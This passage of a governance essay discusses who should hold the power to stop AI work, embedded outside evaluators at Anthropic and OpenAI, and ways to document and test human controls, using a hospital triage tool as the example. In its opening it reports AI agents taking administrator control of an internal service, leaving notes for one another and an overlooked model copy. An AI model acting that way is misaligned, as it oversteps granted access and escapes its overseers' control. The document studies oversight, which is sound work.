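which is a probability of about 9 per cent. If the signs are otherwise independent, someone who sees all three should put the odds at

(1/99) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10

or about 91 per cent. Three teams with one sign each could all reasonably let the run continue, while one person with the same three signs should stop it. The evidence at OpenAI was stronger than this by 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service.

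The second reading therefore explains more of the Hugging Face case, while the first explains more of Anthropic's. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI could have restarted the test a few days later with the same gaps in its knowledge, as it did on 7 July. But a stop would have given someone time to ask the team that had seen the messages in May. OpenAI is now writing rules on which signs of misbehaviour staff must escalate and how serious each one is. Under such rules, the staff on call in June would not have had to decide for themselves whether agents leaving notes for one another justified interrupting a test.

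## Who should hold the power to refuse, and how can outsiders test it?

Under the rules OpenAI is writing, its own staff will still decide whether to stop a test. The power to refuse could instead lie with the organisation that uses an AI system, with an independent supervisor inside the developer, or with the state.

Suppose a hospital rents a triage tool for its emergency department. The tool reads each arriving patient's symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, assigns a category from 1 (immediate) to 5 (can wait), and orders the queue by category. The table compares the parties that might refuse to let it run.

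| Who | What it can know | What it can stop | Why it might say yes too easily | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Results from training, testing and other customers | Training, release, updates and any copy on its own servers | Sales, and fear of falling behind rivals | It judges its own product and knows little about the hospital |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Its patients, staff and procedures | Each use on its own premises | Lower costs, and money it has already spent | It can't see hidden faults in the model |
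| Independent supervisor inside the developer | Much of what the developer's staff know, if they share it | Whatever a contract or law allows | A wish to stay on good terms with the people nearby | It depends on the developer for information and expertise |
| State | Whatever the law makes companies disclose | Sales and use within its borders | Tax revenue, economic growth and its own use of AI | It acts slowly and could abuse the power |

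### Developer or deployer?

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares the developer's claim with the deployer's. The case for the developer is that it sees dangerous capabilities first. Wang finds this view in Dario Amodei's essays and in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies on the company's own risk reports and executives. The case for the deployer is that it authorises the action and must answer for the result.

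The developer of the triage tool may know from tests elsewhere that it underestimates heart attacks in people with diabetes, while the hospital knows that its only heart specialist is away tonight. Wang's own examples are ordinary office tasks, such as an agent sending documents to an outside law firm. The agent developer's safeguards can refuse an obviously dangerous transfer, but the developer doesn't know whether its customer has approved the firm.

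Wang rates the deployer and the developer on six criteria. The deployer does better on five: bearing the consequences, knowing the context, working with software from several suppliers, leaving evidence of each decision, and avoiding a concentration of power. The developer does better only at spotting dangerous capabilities early. This count means little by itself because one criterion can outweigh the rest. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer's early warning matters more than the quality of the deployer's records. The ratings are also Wang's judgement, and Wang acknowledges a possible bias towards deployer-centred designs, since the paper promotes one from Wang's earlier work.

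Wang concludes that developers and deployers should share authority. The developer would decide whether to release a model or give it dangerous tools, and the deployer would decide whether to allow a particular action. Where both kinds of risk matter, both would have to agree. Wang reads American, Singaporean and Japanese guidance as placing most responsibility with deployers, and EU law as placing more of it with developers while also giving deployers duties. One objection is that some deployers will govern badly. Wang replies that developers can set minimum safeguards for everyone, but that these can't replace local decisions.

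Wang calls the deployer the "consequence-bearer", a term that fits a bank losing its own money better than a hospital. If the tool sends a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue, the hospital may have to pay compensation, but the patient may die. This is a good reason to give a say to someone who works for neither the developer nor the hospital.

### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

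Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, including early ones such as which incidents to class as minor. A record of each decision would include the evidence, any objections, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary that named the person responsible but not those who objected, so that junior staff could object safely. At OpenAI, such a record would have shown who decided on 27 June that the test need not stop, and on what evidence.

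They would also place a supervisory team inside each frontier laboratory, with an employee's access and the authority to halt any action on a short, published list. The list they suggest covers starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting agents work outside a sandbox. Participating laboratories would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no laboratory paid its own supervisors directly. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

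Their model is bank supervision, which in the United States began as an agreement among banks. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its member banks and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination.

Finally, each laboratory would publish two figures for every new model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. The independent side would define the review beforehand, so that the review has an end even if nobody fully understands the model. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every *b* = 4 months, and its only review team needs *c* = 6 months for each. The time from the completion of the *n*th model to the end of its review is

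*c* + (*n* − 1)(*c* − *b*)

The delay is six months for the first model, eight for the second and ten for the third. After two years, the laboratory has finished six models and the team has checked three. A second team would stop the delay from growing, but every review would still end two months after the next model was ready.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the figures as a warning of "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory moves on to the next model before anyone has properly assessed the problems of the last. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. They want the supervisor to time both stages, because a laboratory could manipulate the figures, for example by starting the building clock late.

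For now, the four authors ask laboratories only to publish this information, which any laboratory could do alone. Giving outsiders the power to stop something would require a contract, and eventually a law. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in such records becoming common.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company, permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Earlier reviews had depended more heavily on what a company chose to show. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of Anthropic's February risk report, noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence and that METR had seen only some of it.

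Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

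The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

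NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. When Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. thezvi concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. This seems right, since real employees can talk to colleagues without asking the company first.

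According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo did obtain one useful right: it may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. For example, if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

None of this appears to let an outsider halt anything. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop its work. The terms reported since then cover what evaluators may see and publish. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can warn the company and perhaps the public, but a report at the end of a four-month assessment may come too late to affect a training run.

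The state has stronger powers but tends to use them later. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court might order OpenAI to change its practices, but only long after those incidents.

### The case against an outside veto

One objection is that supervisors come to serve the organisations they supervise. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions from Enron and signed its accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, one of its evaluators, although the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), in many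 cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams.

A common fund would remove one source of pressure. But supervisors would still depend on the laboratory for information, and many would have worked for a laboratory or hope to work for one. Even an independent supervisor may hesitate to act. The Swiss regulator FINMA had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

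Supervisors may also have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. This is one vendor's opinion, but a rough calculation supports it. At one minute per item, six people working 35-hour weeks would need more than five weeks just to read the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July.

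Unnecessary stops are expensive too. Suppose a two-week halt costs a laboratory $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion failure. The halt is worthwhile if the failure has more than a 1 per cent chance of happening (50 million / 5 billion). A six-month halt costs 13 times as much, so the chance would have to be above 13 per cent. This supports Rosenbacke and colleagues' suggestion of a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. But somebody still has to estimate the chance of failure, and a two-week halt may only postpone the failure.

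If only one laboratory accepts a veto, it may also fall behind its rivals without making the world any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore make stops binding only once an agreed number of laboratories have signed up. This protects the first to sign, but lets the least cautious laboratories delay the scheme by staying out.

Finally, Pete Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic reflected the fear that a veto gives power to whoever holds it. A supervisor who could block a release might favour a competitor or give in to a government. The power to refuse is less dangerous than the power to command, because the supervisor couldn't order a laboratory to build anything. Published reasons and fixed terms would reduce the danger further.

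Giving all four parties a general veto would make abuse by any one of them matter more. It would also block many safe systems. If each party independently refused 5 per cent of them, the four together would block about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95^4). It makes more sense to limit each veto to what its holder knows best. The hospital, for example, could refuse the triage tool in its own emergency department but couldn't stop the developer from training a new one.

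### Documenting a control

Whoever has the power to refuse, outsiders need a way to find out whether it works. Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven fields for documenting each method of control or oversight. Suppose the hospital claims that its nurse in charge can correct or stop the triage tool. Its form might look like this:

| Field | What belongs there | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
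| Oversight / control | A name or short description of the method | The nurse in charge can reorder the queue or switch the tool off |
| Time-scope and type | Whether it works before, during or after the system acts, and what type it is | During use; human control |
| Purpose / risks mitigated | The risks it addresses, from the organisation's list | The tool puts a patient with a heart attack in category 4 or 5 |
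| Human involvement | What people do | The nurse looks at each new patient and category, but the queue moves without her approval |
| Feasibility conditions | What must be true for the method to work | At most 20 arrivals an hour; she can see the patient's readings; paper forms are ready |
| Failure modes | How the method could fail or miss a risk | She trusts a low category; several ambulances arrive together; she gets out of practice |
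| Review plan | How and when someone reviews the method | A doctor from another hospital re-examines 200 cases every three months and after each update |

An outsider can learn from the name which power to test, and from the type that it depends on a person. The time-scope shows that the nurse can act while a patient is waiting, unlike a doctor who reviews the case next month. Naming the risk stops the hospital from presenting her as a safeguard against everything. She does nothing to prevent a leak of medical records, for example, so that risk needs its own form. The entry on human involvement states that she is on the loop, so a wrong category takes effect unless she notices it.

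The feasibility conditions are the easiest for outsiders to check. Twenty arrivals an hour leave the nurse three minutes for each patient. If the hospital's records show 34 arrivals between seven and eight on most Monday evenings, she has less than two minutes for each, and the claim fails on those evenings whatever the software does.

Manheim and Homewood provide lists of failure modes to start from. Those for human control include boredom, fatigue from too many alerts, and loss of skill. The review plan then gives the hospital a chance to find failures that are not on the lists.

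A completed form doesn't show that the method is good enough. Manheim and Homewood want a separate argument for that, and suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists, which multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the nurse looks at 90 per cent of the patients whom the tool has wrongly put in a low category, recognises the error in 60 per cent of those cases, and moves 95 per cent of the patients she recognises forward in time. She corrects

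0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

or about half of the errors. A faster screen that raised the last figure to 100 per cent would increase the total only to 54 per cent, while training that raised the middle figure to 80 per cent would increase it to 68.

### How mature is the supervision?

Manheim and Homewood also adapt a Microsoft scale to rate how well a team supervises its systems:

| Level | What the team does |
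|---|---|
| 1 | Has not defined its risks; any controls count as "safety-washing" |
| 2 | Works from a patchy view of the risks and uses methods that miss important ones |
| 3 | Publicly and correctly matches risks to methods, but has no full process that covers and monitors every important risk |
| 4 | Also weighs trade-offs and publishes its safeguards, but only for some stages of development, or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews |
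| 5 | Covers all appropriate risks, including those disclosed for similar systems, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new uses and unknown risks |

A hospital with one good form and no list of its other risks would reach level 2 at best. The scale mostly measures planning, documentation and monitoring, so a hospital could reach level 4 while its nurses missed half of the tool's errors.

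### Testing whether the control works

*The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* (Loring and Baptista, 2026) applies to AI a distinction auditors have long made between a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness. A well-designed control would work if everyone carried it out as planned. The hospital's design is poor if the nurse sees only the category, not the readings behind it. Implementation means the control exists, which it doesn't at night if nobody gave the night staff the password. Operating effectiveness means it works consistently over time, including on busy evenings when the nurses are tempted to stop looking.

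A record of one successful override shows only that the control worked once. If an auditor examines 60 randomly chosen shifts and finds no failures, she can be 95 per cent confident that the control fails on at most about 5 per cent of shifts. This assumes the records would reveal a failure.

Loring and Baptista suggest tracing a control through eight elements: what triggers it, who performs it, what information and authority that person has, when it happens, what evidence it leaves, how the organisation responds to a problem, and whether the problem changes future practice. The authority element is a useful addition because Manheim and Homewood's form has no field for it.

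A stop drill tests several of these elements at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as only a claim, and they want an independent observer at the test. If a laboratory has never stopped anything, they would prefer it to say so rather than describe its procedures.

Suppose the hospital wants a doctor to examine every patient with chest pain within ten minutes. At two o'clock one Sunday morning, without warning the staff, an observer adds five fictitious patients with chest pain to the queue, all in category 5. An extra doctor stands by to protect the real patients. The nurse takes four minutes to realise that the tool is unreliable, and another seven to reach the manager who knows the password. The tool then stops within seconds, but the staff need 12 more minutes to set up a queue on paper. The hospital fails the drill even though the off switch works.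 Giving the nurse the password would save seven minutes, and keeping a paper queue ready could save most of the last 12.

One drill covers only one type of failure, and staff who know it is coming will be unusually alert. Even after ten successful drills in a row, the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A developer's drill should also include a search for other copies of the model, since OpenAI overlooked a copy in July.

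### What evidence would refute the hospital's claims?

A claim of real-time command is false if the command arrives after the intervention window closes. The Sunday drill therefore refutes the claim that the nurse can stop the tool in time at night, although she might manage it during the day, when the manager is in the next room. If she failed to notice a patient she could have helped, that would also count against the claim.

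One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of guaranteed enforcement. Suppose the hospital claims that its software never lets the tool put a patient who reports chest pain in category 4 or 5. If a patient types "tight chest" and the tool puts them in category 5, the claim is false. It is also false if a maintenance login lets the tool bypass the rule, even if the tool has never done so. If the hospital claimed only that such errors affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, a single error would not refute the claim, but three among 500 patients would be strong evidence against it. At a rate of one in 1,000, three or more errors would occur in only about one in 70 groups of that size.

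The hospital may also claim procedural authorisation, for example that no version of the tool runs until the medical director has approved it. A server log showing that a new version started on Monday, two days before she signed the form, would refute this claim, as would evidence that the children's ward is using a tool she approved only for adults. An injury caused by an approved version would not refute it, because she may have followed every rule and still misjudged the risk.

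The hospital holds most of the evidence that could prove its claims wrong. It could state in advance which findings would make it withdraw each claim. It could also let an outside auditor choose which nights to hold drills, which symptoms to type in and which server logs to read.
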